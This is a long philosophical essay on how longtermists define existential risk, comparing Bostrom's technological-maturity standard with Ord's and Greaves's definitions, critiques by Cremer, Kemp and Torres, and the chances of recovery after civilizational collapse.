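# Existential Risk Defined by Technological Maturity: Is It the Right Standard for Comparing Risks?

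## What longtermists mean by existential risk

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will end early, or will survive but permanently lose most of what it could have achieved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in 2002. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, use the concept as one of their main tools for deciding which dangers deserve attention first. Some apply a narrower test, the maturity standard. Under this standard, a catastrophe is existential if it permanently prevents humanity from reaching technological maturity, the state of having nearly all the capabilities that physics allows.

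Suppose climate change sets off famines and wars that kill a billion people, and the survivors rebuild over the following century. Suppose also that there is a small chance, perhaps one in a hundred, that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently cripples civilization. Under the maturity standard, the climate disaster is not existential, even if it is certain to happen, because it would delay technological maturity without preventing it. The AI catastrophe would normally count as existential. The standard itself only classifies catastrophes as existential or not. Longtermists rank the AI risk as worse when they combine the standard with a rule for weighing chances against stakes.

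### Longtermism and expected value

That rule is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A programme certain to save 100 lives has an expected value of 100 lives. A gamble with a one-in-ten chance of saving 5,000 people, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 500. Someone who goes by expected value takes the gamble, although it will most likely save nobody. If the future could hold vastly more people than the present, a small chance of losing all of it can outweigh a very large loss today.

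The sum comes out that way only if it includes future people. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defended counting them in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020). He thinks most people would agree, if pressed, that a child's suffering matters just as much a hundred years from now as today. If things mattered one per cent less for each year that they lie in the future, an older brother's life would be worth more than his younger brother's, even if the two lives were equally long and contained the same experiences. Few people will accept that. Ord does not dispute the usual economic reason for discounting, which is that money is more useful to have early. Strong longtermism is the stronger view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions.

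Ord uses the idea of existential risk to explain why we shouldn't leave people in the future to solve all their own problems, even though they will probably be richer and more capable than we are. Later generations can repair most damage, but they can do nothing about a loss that prevents them from existing or takes away their means of recovery.

### The wording in 2002, 2013 and 2020

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He contrasted these with "endurable" global dangers, which humanity could recover from or find ways to cope with. His examples of endurable dangers include moderate global warming, a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, though he added that endurable does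 not mean acceptable. The same hazard can be endurable or existential depending on its severity. For example, he lists runaway warming, which may have happened on Venus, among the ways intelligent life might go extinct.

In this usage, risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have. Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because nobody could yet rule it out and people have to act on the evidence they have.

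In 2013, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* revised Bostrom's definition of an existential risk to one that threatens either a "premature" end to intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" matters because everything ends eventually. Bostrom counts it as an existential success if humanity realizes a reasonably large part of its potential before dying out in the heat death of the universe. The word "desirable" puts a value judgement into the general definition. In 2002, the word was not in the general definition but in the definition of one of Bostrom's four categories of existential risk.

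In the introduction to *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) shortens the definition to risks that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition doesn't list extinction separately because an extinct species has no potential left to lose. Extinction is the most obvious way to lose that potential, and Ord's other two are an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and an inescapable dystopia. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares this definition with Bostrom's 2013 wording and finds the two essentially equivalent.

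The shorter wording is neater, but it leaves the word "potential" open to interpretation. Ord told his interviewer that he meant the value of the best futures realistically open to us. Greaves thinks this is inadequate because a catastrophe could leave a good future barely possible but extremely unlikely. She prefers to speak of a loss of expected value. The two readings give the same answer in most of the cases that longtermists discuss.

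The word "humanity" is harder to define. Bostrom uses it for Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He thinks a biological species is the wrong thing to care about, because if our descendants changed so much that they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. Taken literally, though, his definition also covers machines that nobody would want as successors. Ord includes "our rightful heirs", among them digital minds that could fulfil our potential, but excludes any successor whose existence has very little value. When Greaves considers a definition based on extinction alone, she also requires that the life be sentient.

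### Scope, severity and global catastrophic risk

Bostrom places existential risks on a grid. One side of it is scope, or how many people a disaster affects, and the other is severity, or how badly it affects them. The 2002 grid had six boxes. In 2013 Bostrom enlarged it to fifteen and filled them with examples:

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational (all or almost all future generations) | Loss of one species of beetle | Ageing | **Existential risk** |
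| Trans-generational (numerous generations) | Loss of one Picasso painting | Destruction of cultural heritage | Dark age |
| Global | Warming of 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

"Crushing" means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Probability would be a third axis, rising out of the page. At any given probability, risks are more serious towards the top right corner.

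A climate disaster that kills a billion people and is over within a century belongs in the grid's "crushing" column, near the global tyranny and the dark age. It would reach the top row only if its effects lasted through all or almost all later generations. *A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that the vertical axis of an earlier version of this grid mixes two things. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how far a disaster spreads in space, while "trans-generational" describes how long it lasts. The objection is fair, and it applies to the 2013 grid too. The maturity standard depends on whether a disaster is permanent, but the grid treats permanence as one more step up in the number of people affected.

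A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great worldwide harm, whether or not humanity would recover. Existential risks are the extreme cases within this much larger group. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Ord mentions one threshold in use for a global catastrophe, a single disaster that kills at least ten per cent of the world's population. A billion deaths would pass it today. The Black Death may have passed it too, since it killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's population and perhaps one person in ten worldwide. But European civilization did not collapse, and Ord does not count the Black Death as having posed an existential risk.

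A discussion published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving avoids both terms because their use varies so much and because what they cover depends on long-term consequences that are very hard to predict. It instead uses "Level 1" for events that kill hundreds of millions of people and "Level 2" for events that kill everyone. These categories are easier to apply because they depend only on the number of deaths. But a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions is a Level 1 event whether or not civilization recovers, while Bostrom's definition counts it as existential only if civilization never recovers.

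### The four classes, and where the maturity standard stops

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes and refers to technological maturity in describing each. He defines technological maturity as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

Human extinction, the first class, happens when humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity. An example would be an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time and then kills nearly everyone it infects, with the last survivors dying soon after.

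In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Greaves gives the example of an all-out nuclear war that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, after which advanced technological civilization never re-emerges. Stagnation could also happen without a collapse, if a world government that nobody could overthrow stopped technological progress.

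In a flawed realization, humanity does reach technological maturity, "but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed". By "dismally" Bostrom means that the outcome realizes only a small part of the value that was possible, and by "irremediably" that nobody can feasibly fix it afterwards. In his best-known example, machines without conscious experience replace biological intelligence. The resulting civilization might be enormously rich and capable, but there would arguably be nobody in it to enjoy its wealth.

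The last class is subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them, for instance by meeting a hostile extraterrestrial civilization. Bostrom includes this class mainly for completeness. He thinks the only thing people can do now about events after maturity is to make sure humanity gets there in good condition.

In extinction and stagnation, humanity fails to reach technological maturity. In flawed realization and subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity but things still go wrong. The maturity standard covers only the first two, so it is just part of Bostrom's definition, though some people use it as the whole. Bostrom sets subsequent ruination aside for practical purposes, which leaves flawed realization as the omission that matters for present decisions.

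The standard has changed since 2002, from posthumanity to technological maturity. Bostrom's first list had a category called "crunches", in which human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity". A footnote defines posthumanity as a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives. Technological maturity is defined by what a civilization can do, regardless of who lives in it or how well they live. The 2013 paper also applied the standard to extinction, which the 2002 list had described simply as a sudden disaster.

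Someone might want to stop at the first two classes because, as Bostrom points out, he specifies extinction and stagnation by purely descriptive criteria, whereas flawed realization and subsequent ruination depend on a judgement about value. Two people who disagree about what makes a future good can still agree on whether humanity has died out or its technology has permanently stopped advancing. Greaves discusses the general practice of replacing the evaluative words in a definition with descriptive ones that seem to pick out the important cases. The new definition is often narrower, and how well it matches the old one depends on the empirical and moral beliefs of the person who made the swap. The maturity standard fits her description closely. It will match the full definition only for someone who expects that a technologically mature civilization would almost certainly be a good one.

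Oddly, the purely descriptive classes count all premature extinction as existential catastrophe, even in scenarios that would be relatively benign on some theories of value. This is because Bostrom's definition does not require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered, though he expects that it usually will be.

The maturity standard differs most clearly from the full definition in a future that Bostrom thinks almost everyone would condemn. A small human population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, surrounded by great technological capabilities that it does not use. If those capabilities amount to maturity, this future is not an existential catastrophe under the maturity standard, but it is under the full definition unless someone reverses the situation.

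The full definition and the maturity standard also classify a civilization of unconscious machines differently. Bostrom says in a note that a sufficiently powerful machine civilization would count as technologically mature, and his broad sense of "humanity" can include the machines. Under the maturity standard, whether an AI that killed every human being had caused an existential catastrophe could therefore depend on what it did next. If it shut down or stagnated, humanity would have failed to reach maturity. If it built a mature civilization, the full definition could still count the outcome as an existential catastrophe, as a flawed realization. The maturity standard would not, unless its users took "humanity" in a narrower sense than Bostrom does.

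## Why technological maturity is used as the yardstick

Bostrom chose technological maturity as the yardstick for catastrophes because of what a civilization could do once it got there. His choice does not require valuing technology for its own sake, which few people do.

### From technology to value

In Bostrom's account, a mature civilization could settle space on a large scale by sending out automated probes that build copies of themselves. It could redesign human biology. It could also build extremely powerful computers and run conscious minds on them, including whole-brain emulations (working software copies of human brains).

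These abilities would let people do more good, because better technology gets more out of each unit of matter and energy, and space settlement brings far more matter and energy within reach. A civilization with both abilities could support "astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives". Bostrom concludes that permanently losing the chance of this is, prima facie, an enormous loss.

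"Prima facie" means at first sight. The qualification matters because Bostrom argues that a mature civilization could produce great value, which leaves open whether it would. Someone who expected such civilizations to be miserable would have no reason to regret missing one. To conclude that maturity would be valuable, we also have to believe that people with the power to do so much good would probably do a fair amount of it.

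The argument also depends on how we add up lives. Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. He presents these assumptions as a simplified version of one family of moral theories and does not try to prove them. The best-known theory in that family is total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total wellbeing. Someone who sees no reason to bring more happy people into existence will think that much less is at stake.

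The yardstick measures whether humanity reaches technological maturity, regardless of how soon. Bostrom's reason is that nearly all the value would come late. Because nothing travels faster than light, a newly mature civilization would need billions of years to gather even one per cent of the resources it could eventually reach. It would start with one planet and perhaps some nearby parts of its solar system. Bostrom therefore describes a delay of several million years as "brief". On this measure, a disaster that sets technology back by a thousand years causes almost no loss, whatever it does to the people who live through it, as long as their descendants recover.

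### How many lives are at stake

Bostrom gives three estimates of how much life the future could hold. He states the Earth estimate in lives and the other two in years of life. The table converts between the two units at 100 years per life.

| Who is counted | Years of life | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10³⁴ | 10³² |
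| Emulated minds across the reachable universe | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² |

For the Earth estimate, Bostrom follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in supposing that the planet will stay habitable for at least another billion years. He adds that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. Together these figures give at least 10¹⁸ years of life, enough for 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each.

The estimate for humans in space starts from the part of the universe we could ever reach, given its accelerating expansion. Bostrom assumes that one planet for every thousand stars could support a billion people for a billion years. Each would hold as much life as Earth does in the first estimate, so his total implies about 10¹⁶ such planets.

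For emulated minds, Bostrom uses a figure from the futurist Robert Bradbury, who thought that efficient computers built with advanced nanotechnology could draw enough power from one star to perform 10⁴² operations a second. If a human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, one star could run 10²⁵ minds at once. Bostrom assumes that stars last five billion years on average and that no new ones form. He then adds up the total for all the reachable stars and gets at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience.

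Bostrom admits that several of these inputs are debatable but says that changing them by a few orders of magnitude would hardly affect the conclusion. That is true of the number of stars or the speed of a brain, but not of whether a software copy of a brain would be conscious, because if it would not, the last row of the table falls to zero. Bostrom responds by giving the largest estimate only a one per cent chance of being right, which still leaves an expected 10⁵⁰ lives. Whether such a small chance of such a large number should decide what anyone does is a separate problem, which arises again when longtermists rank risks.

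The Earth estimate of 10¹⁶ lives gives us a reason to avoid extinction but no reason to care about reaching technological maturity, because a billion people could live on one planet for a billion years with technology not much better than today's. The reason to care about maturity has to come from the other two estimates. A society that stayed on Earth would realize about one part in 10¹⁶ of the estimate for humans in space, and one part in 10³⁶ of the estimate for emulated minds.

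### What a descriptive yardstick gains

Bostrom's criteria for extinction and permanent stagnation are descriptive, so people can apply them without first agreeing on what makes a future good. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether a larger population is better, how much inequality matters, when a life is worth living and whether people should alter human nature.

Capability is also useful for many different ends. Bostrom argues that mature technology would make most resources interchangeable, so a civilization could use them for whatever it valued. For example, people who care about the suffering of wild animals can do little about it now, but a mature civilization could do much more. Bostrom suggests that if helping those animals is an important value, a civilization that reached maturity but didn't help them might count as a flawed realization.

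Despite these advantages, the yardstick isn't neutral. Whether a civilization has reached maturity is a factual question, but using maturity as the standard requires a judgment that reaching it matters. Someone could devise an equally factual test based on the survival of written language or of tropical rainforest. We would accept either as a standard for the worst catastrophes only if we already thought that those things mattered most. The importance of Bostrom's standard likewise depends on his argument about value. The facts may also be hard to establish, since nobody knows how close any given technology is to the feasible maximum.

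A civilization meets Bostrom's standard if it could develop and deploy all the technologies in question easily and quickly once it decided to. It does not have to use its capabilities, or even to have built them all. People who could settle the galaxy but prefer to stay at home would have reached technological maturity.

### The happy plateau

In one hypothetical future, a billion people live in peace, using technology close to today's. They are healthy, share what they have fairly, and look after the land. Their society lasts a billion years, until the brightening sun makes Earth uninhabitable and everyone dies because nobody can leave. By then, about 10¹⁶ people have lived good lives.

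Under the maturity standard, whatever permanently stopped this society from advancing was an existential catastrophe. Bostrom calls this kind of stagnation "plateauing", where progress levels off far below maturity, though perhaps somewhat above today's level. A plateau counts as a catastrophe under his definition even if the people living on it are happy.

Anyone who shares Bostrom's assumptions about value and takes his larger estimates seriously has good reason to count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, even in a happy society. Such a society would have 10¹⁶ more lives than if humanity went extinct immediately, but a mature civilization full of emulated minds would have roughly 10⁵² more lives than the stagnant one. The happy society would therefore lose nearly everything humanity could have had, even though nobody in it would feel the loss. Bostrom's main reason for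 counting stagnation as existential is that inefficiency adds up to a vast loss over such a long future. He also mentions that a stagnant humanity might not outlive the Earth.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that Bostrom's definition puts a nuclear war that soon wipes out humanity in the same category as a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress. They expect many people to find it counterintuitive to treat the two as morally equivalent.

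Strictly, two outcomes can both be existential catastrophes without being equally bad, and on Bostrom's own assumptions the plateau is better than early extinction by 10¹⁶ good lives. But he also says that the different classes of existential catastrophe are of "comparable seriousness", and on his largest estimate the difference between these two almost disappears. Cremer and Kemp therefore describe his position fairly. But they have no survey that asked people about this case, so their claim about what most people would think is a plausible guess.

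People can reject the verdict and still care about the distant future. The philosopher Rupert Read, in *Is “longtermism” the cure or the sickness?*, wants us to plan for the 777th generation, but he thinks it could be dangerous to say that what really matters is our potential to become posthuman or settle space.

Longtermists themselves are divided. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a defence of the view for readers new to it, accepts that humanity might fulfil its potential by staying on Earth for the next billion years, in human bodies, on a more peaceful and equal planet. Similarly, Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, says in *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism* (2021) that if humanity thought the matter through and decided never to leave Earth or become posthuman, longtermists would not necessarily regard its potential as destroyed. They could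 see the decision as one way of using that potential.

How the society reached its plateau therefore matters. Suppose it develops every technology that physics allows and then returns to the same quiet life. Because it has reached maturity, there is no catastrophe under the maturity standard, even though daily life is the same as before. Bostrom's full definition might count this as a flawed realization, because the society achieves only a small part of the value it could. But a flawed realization has to be irremediable, and this one is not if a later generation can change course.

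Suppose the society never develops the technology, although every generation is free to. This is still permanent stagnation under Bostrom's wording. It would not be under a definition that required something to prevent the society from reaching maturity, at least until the Earth became uninhabitable. Someone who is troubled by a plateau enforced by a world government, but not by one that each generation freely chooses, cares more about freedom than about technology.

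### The ideal behind the definition

Cremer and Kemp trace the verdict on the happy plateau to the "techno-utopian approach", their name for a set of beliefs on which they think the study of existential risk was founded. These beliefs are total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism (the view that there is value in exploring forms of life beyond the present human one). Together, they imply that what we must not lose is a future with enormous numbers of enhanced or artificial beings. Cremer and Kemp offer this as a simplified type and accept that individual writers depart from it.

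Bostrom's text supports part of the charge. He writes that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Technological maturity includes the ability to enhance human beings and to create artificial minds, so a society that permanently lacked those abilities would fall short of the standard. But Cremer and Kemp go too far when they say that under Bostrom's scheme anything less than the full exploitation of available matter is a failure. He asks only that the capabilities be available, and his word "dismally" implies that a future can be far from perfect without counting as a failure.

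Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the ideal is unpopular is mixed. In one survey they cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that judge actions by their results. Total utilitarians can only be a fraction of that group. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was between 30 and 33. Because the respondents had all joined a transhumanist organization, the survey doesn't show how many other people would like to live much longer or be free of disease. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how the wider public would answer. They also say that a moral view can be unrepresentative without being false, but they worry that a whole field whose conclusions affect everybody could come to depend on one contested view.

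The philosopher Émile Torres makes a harsher version of this criticism. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres says that fulfilling "our potential" involves subjugating nature, maximizing economic productivity, replacing humanity with a posthuman species, colonizing the universe and filling it with simulated people. In an Aeon essay the same year, Torres reduced the list to transhumanism, space expansion and a moral view close to total utilitarianism. Torres also argues that the ideal leads people to neglect those who are suffering now, but that objection depends on both the definition and how longtermists rank risks.

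The first two items on the Current Affairs list come close to Bostrom's wording, since he defines maturity by economic productivity and control over nature. Torres treats the others as requirements, but Bostrom's definition doesn't require a mature civilization to do them, only that it could. The criticism is stronger when applied to Bostrom's argument for the yardstick. The largest of his three estimates consists entirely of emulated minds, and without it and the estimate for humans in space, there is little reason to call the happy plateau a catastrophe.

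Some defenders of longtermism reply that its critics also hold contested ideals. In the forum discussion *The Phil Torres essay in Aeon attacking longtermism might be ...*, one contributor argues that Torres's position would probably involve shrinking the economy, which most people, especially in the Global South, would not endorse. Even if so, an objection to Torres's ideal does not show that Bostrom's belongs in the definition of existential risk.

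### Studying catastrophe without an ideal

Cremer and Kemp propose removing the ideal and dividing the field into four areas. Researchers on extinction risk would study what makes human extinction more or less likely, and researchers on catastrophic risk would do the same for global disasters. Extinction ethics would cover how bad extinction is and why. What they call existential ethics would cover which forms of society are good or bad, now and in the distant future.

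Under this division, a volcanologist could estimate the chance that an eruption causes a worldwide famine without taking a view on posthumans. The happy plateau would become a question for existential ethics instead of the study of risk. Cremer and Kemp also hope to stop people confusing existential catastrophe with extinction. Journalists have repeatedly reported Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate for this century as the chance of extinction, but it is for existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse and dystopia.

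The proposal works well for estimating probabilities, but a government can't use it to decide how to weigh a small chance of extinction against a larger chance of a permanent dictatorship. That takes a value judgement, whichever researchers make it. Cremer and Kemp know this, and want such judgements to come from open deliberation among many more people. Bostrom's yardstick lets someone compare extinction and stagnation on one scale without waiting for that deliberation, but only if they have already decided that technological maturity is what counts.

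### Keeping options open

Bostrom has a defence of the yardstick that does not depend on counting emulated minds. He argues that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, and may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. If so, we should try to leave our descendants able to work out what is worth doing and then do it. He hopes they will have better judgement, better ways of cooperating globally, far more powerful technology and uncorrupted values. An existential catastrophe would take away the chance to leave them in that position.

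Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time, though wind and weather will eventually destroy it, and it can drift in space almost indefinitely. It cannot stay in mid-air for long, and saving fuel to hover a little longer only delays the crash. Bostrom thinks humanity is in mid-air now and should look for a safe path to a better resting place instead of trying to stay where it is.

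The happy plateau is like the rocket on the pad. Life there is comfortable for a billion years and then ends. We might accept that if we were certain that no better life was available, but without that certainty, making the plateau permanent means risking the whole future on our current view of what is best. I think this is the better argument for the yardstick, because a person can accept it without wanting to become posthuman or thinking that more people always make the world better.

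However, this argument gives us a reason to keep technological maturity achievable, but not to achieve it, and a plateau that people can leave whenever they like also keeps it achievable. Technology can also close off options. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might turn out to be a weapon that is easy to make and impossible to defend against. He accepts that the shortest path to maturity may not be the best, and that gaining some capabilities before enough wisdom and cooperation might doom a civilization.

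Cremer and Kemp object that people who want to preserve options presumably mean only the options worth having. Nobody wants to preserve the option of bringing back slavery, for example. But to say which options matter, or which societies are dystopias, we have to rely on some of the values we had hoped to settle later. People will also disagree about what endangers the options. A transhumanist may think slowing technological progress endangers them, while others think speeding it up does.

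*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* uses the idea of open options to answer Torres. It reads Bostrom and Ord as objecting only to permanently ruling out a posthuman future, and as wanting later generations to make the choice. This answers the claim that longtermists must want to replace humanity, but it is less of an answer to people who object to any civilization having the powers that maturity requires. A mature civilization must be able to remake human beings and create new kinds of mind, even if it never does either. Someone who thinks no society could be trusted with such powers will not find the standard neutral.

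### Support from other moral views

Bostrom also argues that non-utilitarians have reasons to prevent existential catastrophe. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast shared project. The project includes the search for a more just and peaceful society, the pursuit of knowledge, the arts, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Bostrom adds that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, and that most people might favour preventing such catastrophes if they thought carefully about it.

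All of this gives us a strong reason to avoid extinction, which would end Adams's project outright. It gives us a much less clear reason to avoid the happy plateau, where people could go on seeking justice, making art and raising grandchildren for a billion years. Some scientific work might stop, but most of what Adams describes would continue. Cremer and Kemp make the related point that these other moral views explain why we should worry about extinction without giving us a reason to accept strong longtermism. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born.

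### From maturity to potential

Ord's definition refers to humanity's "longterm potential" and leaves out technological maturity. He wants humanity first to reduce existential risk to a low level and then to hold a "Long Reflection", a patient, collective discussion of what to do with its future. Belfield regards this as a crucial change from Bostrom. He says that supporters of the Long Reflection would postpone transhumanist enhancement and large-scale space settlement until it ended, and that longtermists are not committed to any particular result.

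Cremer and Kemp doubt that the change is as deep as it looks. They note that the last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells admiringly on space expansion and human enhancement, and they ask how we could know that our potential was safe before we had worked out what it was through the Long Reflection. They concede that almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would remove many futures that people might reasonably want. These points are enough to justify guarding against extinction, but they don't settle whether a happy plateau destroys humanity's potential, because that depends on which futures we think are best. Cremer and Kemp even see an advantage in Bostrom's wording, because he states his values openly, which makes them easier to dispute.

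Belfield and *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* both maintain that a longtermist need not be a transhumanist or a total utilitarian. *Response*, whose author is not a utilitarian, describes transhumanism as a fringe view among longtermists. Belfield argues that the distant future would matter a great deal even if humanity never left Earth and survived only as long as a typical mammal species, because trillions of people would still be born.

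This is a good defence of longtermism, but it weakens the case for the maturity standard. If losing a long and decent future on Earth is enough to make extinction a disaster beyond comparison, then the people on the happy plateau have avoided that loss. To call their history an existential catastrophe, a longtermist has to return to the larger numbers or argue that these people should have been able to choose something else.

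## When a catastrophe counts as permanent

The happy plateau is an existential catastrophe under the maturity standard only because it never ends. If its people resumed technological progress after a million years and reached maturity, the plateau would count as a long pause. Likewise, a nuclear war that kills seven billion people is an existential catastrophe only if the survivors' descendants never recover.

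Even human extinction may not be permanent if "humanity" means intelligent life from Earth. Bostrom thinks another intelligent species could conceivably evolve in the billion or so years before the sun makes the planet too hot, though this is less likely if the great apes die out with us. He still counts every premature human extinction as an existential catastrophe. Most other large disasters would leave survivors, so classifying them requires forecasting what the survivors' descendants will do over thousands of years.

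### Why stagnation needs a special cause

Bostrom suggests that people would probably rebuild eventually even if a nuclear war caused civilization to collapse worldwide. Anyone who predicts permanent stagnation therefore has to explain what would prevent recovery. The explanation differs for each of the three forms of stagnation he describes.

In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. According to Bostrom, this could happen if the disaster destroyed a resource needed for recovery, or if the human gene pool degenerated irreversibly. It could also happen if someone discovered a way for tiny groups to bring down a civilization and nobody could eradicate the knowledge afterwards.

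Plateauing requires something that keeps technology from advancing. Bostrom thinks the rapid change of modern times makes a plateau look less imminent, but a world regime that blocked new inventions might be impossible to overthrow if it had constant surveillance and chemical control of people's brains.

Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from collapse in 2019 and 2020, doubts that a plateau would last without a regime to enforce it, even if the survivors of a technological disaster wanted nothing more to do with technology. Every group of survivors would have to refuse it, and their descendants would have to keep refusing even though new tools would make their lives easier. She points out that after governments agreed to ban lasers that blind people permanently, developers turned to lasers that blind people temporarily. Forcing the whole world to give up technology would probably take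 advanced weapons and surveillance, which are themselves technology.

Recurrent collapse is a cycle in which civilization falls, recovers and falls again until humanity dies out. Its cause has to be strong enough to destroy civilization everywhere but too weak to kill everyone, and it has to return each time people rebuild, whatever they have learned from earlier failures. Bostrom thinks that the more cycles someone predicts, the less likely the prediction is to come true. Humanity would eventually either escape the cycle and move towards technological maturity or collapse permanently. If each new civilization had a 90 per cent chance of repeating the pattern, the chance of ten repeats in a row would be about 35 per cent, and of fifty about half a per cent.

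Rodriguez's work gives a reason to fear the collapse of civilization. She thinks enough natural resources remain to rebuild once or even a few times, but she is much less sure that they would last through many collapses.

### Delay and foreclosure

A disaster can delay technological maturity or prevent humanity from ever reaching it. In 2003 Bostrom compared the losses from each. He first showed that delay loses a great deal on his assumptions about value. Even if only biological humans count, every second that we put off settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. This seems to support developing technology as fast as possible.

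Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use their resources for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose one per cent of the total. A one-percentage-point rise in existential risk would lose the same amount in expectation. Bostrom therefore estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Any delay we could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. This comparison explains why he later called a delay of several million years "brief" in the 2013 paper.

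At that rate, a disaster that set civilization back by a thousand years would do about as much harm, through the delay alone, as a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The result changes little if the calculation leaves out space. In the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, the philosopher William MacAskill uses a cautious estimate that Earth will remain habitable for humans for perhaps another 500 million years, one per cent of which is five million years.

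A person who cares mainly about people alive now has much more reason to mind a delay, since nobody alive today can wait a thousand years for a cure.

A delay in reaching technological maturity can also end up preventing it. If people need 20,000 years to rebuild, an asteroid or a disease might kill them before they finish. On Bostrom's reckoning, this added danger could matter a great deal, even though the lost time itself would hardly matter.

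### Multiplying two chances

The chance that a collapse will cost humanity its future is the product of two others:

P(permanent loss) = P(collapse) × P(no recovery given collapse)

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that civilization collapses this century. If one collapse in a hundred is permanent, the chance of permanent loss is 10 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.1 per cent. If one in five is permanent, it is 2 per cent. The estimate has risen twentyfold without any change in the chance of collapse. (Disasters that kill everyone directly have to be added separately.)

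No change in the first factor could have had this effect. If only one collapse in a hundred is permanent, then even if a collapse is certain, the chance of permanent loss is 1 per cent. Two people could therefore agree on the chance of a nuclear war and the number of people it would kill, but still differ by a factor of twenty on its existential risk.

Very few people study the second factor. In notes to a podcast with Rodriguez, the careers organization 80,000 Hours observes that no university has a department for it and that governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which their countries may no longer exist. The organization also suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on the question than anyone else. Her main work on it is a draft that she posted more than two years after she stopped writing it, warning that parts were likely to be substantially wrong.

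Researchers who study recovery also tend to ask whether people would regain something like today's technology. The maturity standard requires much more, because a rebuilt civilization would have to survive the invention of nuclear weapons and engineered diseases a second time and then go on to reach maturity. If a collapse made that second attempt more dangerous than our present one, the estimate should include the added danger.

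### What past collapses can tell us

A script from the video series A Happier World, based on the collapse chapter of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, gives several examples of recovery. After the Black Death, Europe's population took about two centuries to return to its earlier level, but the plague did little to hold back the continent's technology or economy. The atomic bomb at Hiroshima killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed nine-tenths of the buildings. Within days the city had some trains and working water pumps, and within about a decade its population had recovered. But the city of Rome, which declined in the fifth century, did not pass its ancient peak population until the 1930s.

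These cases are weak evidence about a worldwide collapse, though they give some reassurance about human resilience. Hiroshima's people could get help from the rest of Japan. While Rome was small, other cities grew, and other societies preserved skills that Europeans later learned. The survivors of a worldwide collapse would have nobody outside it to help or teach them. *A Happier World* says no historical collapse killed more than 20 per cent of the world's people, so there is no direct precedent for the disasters that matter most here.

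Having an old building or tool to look at doesn't always teach people how to make another. Rodriguez notes that people largely lost the ability to build in concrete after the Romans and did not recover it until 1824, although the Pantheon and the Colosseum were still standing. Islanders in Vanuatu once forgot how to make seagoing canoes and were stranded for generations.

### Survivors and their knowledge

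If a disaster killed 99 per cent of the world's population, about 80 million people would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 2500 BC. *A Happier World* argues that the survivors would be far better placed than people were then, because they would inherit machines and buildings, and some would have useful skills such as farming or chemistry.

A much smaller number, perhaps as few as 300 survivors, might be enough to restore the population, according to an estimate by Rodriguez that Wiblin and Harris (2021) discuss in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. If 300 people increased by 1 per cent a year, the population would reach eight billion in about 1,700 years. At a tenth of that rate it would take about 17,000 years, which is still a short delay on Bostrom's scale.

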